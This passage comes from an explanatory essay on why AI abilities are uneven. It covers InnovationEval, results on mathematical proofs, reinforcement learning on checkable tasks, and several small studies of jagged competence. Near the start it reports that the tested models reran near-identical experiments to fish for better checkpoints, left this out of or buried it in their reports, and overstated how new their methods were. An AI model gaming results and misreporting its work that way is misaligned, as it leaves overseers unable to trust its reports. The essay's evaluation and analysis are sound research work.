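Models did much worse when Epoch AI asked them to make a discovery in machine learning. Owen and Bye describe InnovationEval, a test in which a model must invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to develop ideas, run experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

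On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for the method's slower training and for luck from repeated runs. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which gives even a useless method more chances to look good. Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final report. Sol left them out of its report. Both models also overstated how new their methods were.

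A lack of insight can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training. Astra partly rebuilt the method and got the highest score of any model, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

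*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome resembles InnovationEval's.

### Why the two records differ

One likely reason is feedback. A model can check a step in a proof repeatedly with little effort, and luck doesn't affect the result. A better training method may show up only as a small difference between expensive experiments whose results also vary by chance. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested models on a task between these extremes, improving the training of a small language model as measured by one fixed score. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, and Sol closed 36%. From the published scores, Fable appears to have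 kept making progress, closing about 41% of the gap in the first 24 hours and about as much again over the following week. But this contest rewards any improvement, including well-known tricks, whereas InnovationEval requires something new.

Automatic checking probably doesn't explain all of the success in mathematics. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean check. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn only three proofs and repaired 14 others from a release of 722 papers. The model therefore seems able to keep long arguments mostly correct without a complete formal check, though it may have used partial checks as it worked.

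The number of attempts matters too. OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of its problems, but that still amounted to hundreds of successes. InnovationEval had only one problem, and if two models each had a 6% chance of solving it, both would fail about 88% of the time. Epoch AI also chose a human method that had worked, and many human ideas for new training methods presumably don't. Without knowing how often a skilled researcher would match SDPO with the same computing budget, we can't tell how far below people the models were.

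The mathematical results also came from newer or unreleased models, in a year when a few months made a large difference. In June, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system scored 6 out of 10. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved any of the Millennium Prize problems. By early September it had solved one, about the behavior of fluids. Sol and Fable 5 may have been too early to solve InnovationEval, though the newer Astra and Fable 5.1 did not fully solve it either.

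The explanation closest to the wide-but-shallow hypothesis is that models know so many fields that they can connect ideas no single person would bring together. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the disproof used ideas from a distant field, and people substantially improved on the result within weeks. The mathematician Roman Sauer gives another example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favorite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as possible.

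Connecting known ideas can count as deep thinking, since Lunt's description of deep thinking includes forming new connections. Human mathematicians make many discoveries this way. Knowing a trick is not enough to identify which of 4,000 problems it fits, or to work out the rest of a proof, so although broad knowledge can explain where some of the ideas came from, a model still had to develop them.

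### Which version survives?

The claim that language models can only apply insights people have already found is no longer tenable in mathematics. Lunt's claim that ordinary transformers lack something could still be right if looping was essential to these proofs. The companies have not published the designs of their models, and OpenAI reportedly looped part of Astra. But Lunt expected recurrence to help only a little, and did not expect the necessary computing power within ten years.

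The claim about a single forward pass survives, because a model writes these proofs over a great many passes, so they don't test it.

The discoveries also don't refute a narrower version of Lunt's claim, that models have yet to show they can reliably make discoveries when feedback is slow or noisy and nobody has stated exactly what counts as a solution. People chose the 4,000 problems in the October test, and earlier mathematicians had already turned vague questions into precise conjectures. InnovationEval and the study by Kirgis and colleagues come closer to research without that help, but together they cover only three problems.

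A larger test could use 50 recent human discoveries that the models have not seen, half with fast and exact feedback and half with slow and noisy feedback. Researchers from neighboring fields, who also didn't know the answers, would get the same budgets as the models. If models kept up with people in the first half and fell behind in the second, poor feedback would be the main obstacle. If they fell behind in both, their success in mathematics would be due more to something particular to that field, such as its huge written record of precise arguments.

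## What else could explain the uneven abilities?

Developers can train models much harder on proofs than on business plans, because a program can check a proof. That alone could make the models' abilities uneven, even if there were no limit on how many steps they could take. Gaps in the training data, a weak ability to generalize or missing information about the task could have the same effect.

### Practice where answers can be checked

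In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and each reward makes the behavior that earned it more likely. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that for this kind of practice the model must be able to start over and make many attempts, and there must be a way to reward the good ones. Math problems and code with tests meet these conditions, but advising a client whether to settle a lawsuit doesn't, because each case happens once and takes months, and no one learns how the other choice would have turned out.

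This practice expanded greatly in 2025. In another passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy writes that AI companies used computing power originally intended for pretraining to run much longer reinforcement learning, on models of about the same size as before. In his review of that year, reprinted in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy writes that models "spike" in ability near fields with checkable answers.

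Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, contrasts these pressures with evolution. An animal faces many different tasks, and failing at any of them can kill it, which favors general ability. Developers train a model to imitate text, collect rewards on sets of problems and please the average user. This training barely penalizes a model that can't count the r's in "strawberry". The argument requires only that people and models faced different pressures, not that evolution favored every ability. Most people can't multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads, for example, and evolution never rewarded anyone for doing so.

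When no program can check a model's answers, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes such rewards as fragile. Reward models pick up irrelevant features such as an answer's length, and models acting as judges are overconfident and sensitive to the order of the options.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how far training in one area carries over to others. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. In the last two tests below, another AI model judged the answers to open-ended requests.

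| Test | Before training | Math prompts, automatic checker | Math prompts, reward model | Chat prompts, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition math) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 34.3% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 79.4% |

Performance on open-ended work did lag after training on checkable math. More practice of that kind might not help, because a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. The choice of prompts mattered more than the automatic checker. Replacing the checker with a reward model made little difference while the prompts were still about math, but switching to chat prompts made a large difference.

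Training on chat also improved math about as much as training on math did, so training one ability may also improve others. These were short training runs on a small model, and the judge may simply give high scores to the same kinds of chat answers as the reward model. The tests didn't include anything like the work of Epoch AI's staff.

### Training as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn the idea of uneven effort into a formal theory. Each training step moves the model's weights in a direction that lowers the loss. The same step may improve math a lot and planning hardly at all. Let C(i) be the model's performance at ability i, and let g be the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction of the step. The share of the step that goes to ability i is

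E(i) = |⟨∇C(i), g⟩| / Σ |⟨∇C(j), g⟩|, summed over all abilities j

The expression ⟨∇C(i), g⟩ measures how strongly the step affects ability i. The shares always add up to one. Over the whole of training, an ability accumulates a weight W(i), which is the sum of its shares multiplied by the size of each step. If G(i) is the total improvement in ability i, and there are m abilities, then

jaggedness = (1/m) · Σ (G(i) − mean G)²

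Unlike the index J, this formula contains no comparison with people. The main theorem is

jaggedness ≥ α² · (variance of W) − K

Here α is the least improvement that one unit of weight can produce, and the error term K is small when the training steps are small. So if training keeps favoring some abilities, the improvements must be uneven.

The theorem is wrong as stated, because its proof gives a minimum for each improvement and wrongly infers a minimum for the differences between them. Suppose math receives two units of weight early in training, when each unit produces an improvement of 1, and planning receives one unit later, when each unit produces an improvement of 2. Both abilities improve by 2, so jaggedness is zero, but the theorem implies it is at least 0.25. If a unit produces the same improvement throughout training, the theorem holds, but almost by definition, since an ability's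 share is its part of the total improvement.

Under a second theorem, giving one ability more weight within a fixed budget lowers the average improvement that the theory can guarantee for the rest. Shu and Wei add that abilities can be "coupled", so that training one also improves another. The chat practice that raised math scores is an example of strong coupling, where improving one ability doesn't have to weaken another, even with a fixed budget.

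Shu and Wei report no experiments, but they make testable predictions. For example, they expect uneven shares early in training to forecast later jaggedness better than the model's size does. They also expect a larger model with the same narrow training goal to improve broadly but stay uneven. Until someone measures these shares in a real training run, the theory mainly states the explanation precisely and adds little evidence for it.

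### Solving hard puzzles and failing easy ones

Training can also leave gaps within a single skill. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a GPT trained from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. A conventional program solved a million random boards. Bhatia wrote each board and its solution as a sentence, and the model learned to predict these sentences. Each sentence lists the 16 squares of the scrambled board, then the tiles to move. The vocabulary has 17 tokens: the 15 tiles, the empty square and a full stop.

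The trained model failed on only two of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It can't have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

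The model fails on these boards because random boards are almost never this easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably not include one. Every training solution ended with the last move, but the model always reached it after a long list of other moves, and almost certainly never with a nearly solved board written out at the start. Too few steps can't explain the failures, because these boards need fewer steps than any others.

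The experiment shows that narrow training is enough to make a transformer good at hard cases and bad at easy ones. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, which train on text of every difficulty. The gaps in their training data are probably less obvious, and developers can fill the ones they find by adding examples.

### Why users meet the gaps so often

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* treats such gaps as a problem for users who can't see them. It places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and has to interpolate between them. If the nearest known points are a and b, its expected squared error on a task at x is

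error(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at a known point and greatest in the middle of a gap. Averaged over a gap, it is one-sixth of the gap's length.

The paper compares this to a bridge on which spans of 2 and 8 meters alternate. The average span is 5 meters. But 80% of the distance across is on the long spans, so the average span a person experiences while crossing is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A benchmark with one question for each span would reflect the 5-meter average, while users experience the 6.8-meter one. Someone who could tolerate an average of 6 meters would wrongly conclude from the benchmark that the bridge was safe.

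Doubling the number of pylons improves the whole bridge by shortening the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but people still spend 80% of the way on the long spans. Targeted work makes more difference. On one 10-meter stretch of the original bridge, adding a pylon in the middle of the long span lowers the average length of the span a walker is on from 6.8 to 3.6 meters. Adding it in the middle of the short span lowers that average only to 6.6 meters. A benchmark that counts every span equally would score both changes the same.

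The model also includes reasoning as an extra, imperfect estimate of the answer. If e is the error without reasoning and s is the error of the extra estimate, the combined error is e · s / (e + s). With s = 1, an error of 10 falls to 0.91 and an error of 0.1 falls to 0.09. Reasoning thus reduces the largest errors most, but they remain larger than the others.

These results follow from assumptions, and the paper doesn't test them on real models. The result that scale leaves relative unevenness unchanged assumes that new knowledge arrives at random places, but developers often aim it at known failures. The bridge also assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line. Bhatia's users would almost never find the weak spot if they drew boards at random, but a curious person might well try the solved board first.

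### When more examples are not enough

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) tested small networks on a game with a hidden switch. Each round shows the network four numbers, each in one of five slots. A round is high if the numbers in slot 1 add up to 2 or more, which turns the switch on, and low if they add up to 1 or less, which turns it off. A sum between 1 and 2 leaves the switch unchanged. While the switch is on, the next round has a 50% chance of being high and a 25% chance of being low. While it is off, those chances are reversed. The networks trained only to predict these chances.

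The networks learned the parts of the game unevenly. From a network's internal state, a simple classifier could read the total in slot 1 on 97–98% of boards. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, the classifier's accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10% as the network trained. In another version of the game, where every slot affected the prediction, all five totals became readable.

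The networks' average error was less than one-thirtieth of the study's limit. Yet on some sequences that Tsiokos constructed, their predicted chances were off by about 25 percentage points, the error a network would make with the switch in the wrong position. In a later group of three networks, 433 of the 473 misread boards had a slot-1 total close to one of the two cutoffs, although fewer than 4% of all boards do.

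Training on more boards near the cutoffs did not reliably fix this. Tsiokos took other networks that had also learned to calculate the totals and fed those totals directly into the part that made the prediction. With the same training data, misreadings fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. A network can therefore have roughly the right information and still not use it well, as Gong also found with the N-back task.

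Further training could also destroy what a network had learned. Three networks that had calculated the totals correctly for all 1,555 test sequences got only 393, 5 and 518 of them right after a single training step for prediction alone. Even networks that were given the exact totals sometimes failed to predict well, and 19 of the 42 failures that Tsiokos examined closely remain unexplained.

A lack of depth is an unlikely cause, because the game requires only adding at most four numbers, comparing the total with two cutoffs and remembering a switch. But Tsiokos did not vary the depth. The networks were recurrent, not transformers, and had only about 40,000 parameters, so Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems fail in the same way.

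### Do models generalize worse than people?

Sutskever attributes the unevenness to models generalizing far worse than people do. Mitchell illustrates this with a word problem from a study by Apple researchers. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, because size doesn't matter. All the models in the study did substantially worse when problems included such irrelevant details. The study dates from 2025, so it isn't evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Interference between details could also explain the result, even if the models had no general weakness in applying what they had learned.

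*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* makes a related argument about models from early 2025 that failed at sliding puzzles and other simple tasks. It acknowledges that training on these tasks would fix the failures, but argues that it is worrying that all the models' other training had not already done so. On this view, filling gaps one at a time leaves the underlying problem in place, because a person who understands a task doesn't need separate practice for its easiest version.

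Models need far more text than children do, which supports the same conclusion. But children also learn from years of seeing, touching and acting, which a word count leaves out. Mitchell thinks this difference matters, because people are curious, have bodies and actively seek information, while a language model passively learns to predict text. That description of models fits pretraining well, but it fits reinforcement learning less well, because there the model acts and its training depends on the result.

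Some evidence suggests that models generalize better than this explanation implies. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, practice on chat prompts improved performance on math and code, and the strongest models have learned from ten rounds of an unfamiliar board game. Saying that models generalize worse can also do little more than restate that they are jagged. To make it an explanation, researchers would have to measure generalization separately. They could teach people and models a newly invented task with the same examples, check that both had learned it equally well, and then compare them on altered versions. If models fell behind only on the altered versions, Sutskever would be right that they generalize worse, and uneven practice couldn't explain the difference.

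### Missing senses, memory or information

A model sometimes lacks information that a person doing the same task has. The screenwriter August (2026) found that strong models were "shockingly bad" at jigsaw puzzles. A person can see the shape of a piece and feel whether it fits. A language model has only the output of its image processing, which may not include the exact curve of an edge. August's informal trials can't show whether this is the cause, but researchers could test it by giving every edge a written code, with matching codes for matching edges. If the models then solved the puzzles, their difficulty was with seeing the pieces, as it seems to be with seeing the hands of a clock.

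Memory is another difference. An employee remembers which kind of chart the boss sent back last month, but a model has this information only if someone wrote it down and included it in the model's input.

Models often fail because the prompt lacks information that a human expert has. A lawyer who knows the client may remember that its insurance excludes fire during transport, and so recognize how dangerous the cap on liability is. A model that receives only the 200-page contract can't learn about the exclusion, however many layers it has. A fair comparison would give only the contract to a lawyer who has never met the client. If that lawyer also missed the danger, the model's failure wouldn't be evidence of shallow processing.

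A model may also do a task poorly because it is reluctant to do it. If so, it should do better when someone presents the same task in a way that doesn't make it reluctant.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

Training on the weak task should help under almost every explanation, so improvement on that task alone is poor evidence for any of them. Testing whether the improvement spreads to similar tasks is more informative. Longer reasoning is also ambiguous, because it gives a model both more steps and more opportunity to detect that its usual approach doesn't fit. Adding layers or loops is a cleaner test, provided that developers keep the training the same. In the table, the wide-but-shallow hypothesis is the claim that models fail because a single pass has too few steps.

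| Explanation | More layers | Loops | Longer reasoning | Training on the weak task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide but shallow | Large gains on tasks with many dependent steps, small gains elsewhere | The same, with the largest gains on chains of remembered facts | Large gains if the model can write the steps down | Gains until the chain of unwritten steps gets too long |
| Uneven training effort | Some improvement everywhere, but the same weak areas | The same as for layers | Gains mainly on kinds of problems the model has practiced | Large gains, which spread to tasks that share skills with it |
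| Patterns that miss neighboring cases | Little change in the gaps | Little change in the gaps | Gains if the model checks whether its usual pattern fits | Large gains on the added cases, with other gaps remaining |
| Poor generalization | Little change on unfamiliar versions of a task | Little change on unfamiliar versions | Some gains, but unfamiliar versions remain harder than for people | Large gains on that task, small gains on altered versions |
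| Missing senses, memory or information | No gain if the information is absent | No gain if the information is absent | No gain unless the model can look the information up or ask for it | Gains if the model can learn to read its input better, none if the input lacks what it needs |
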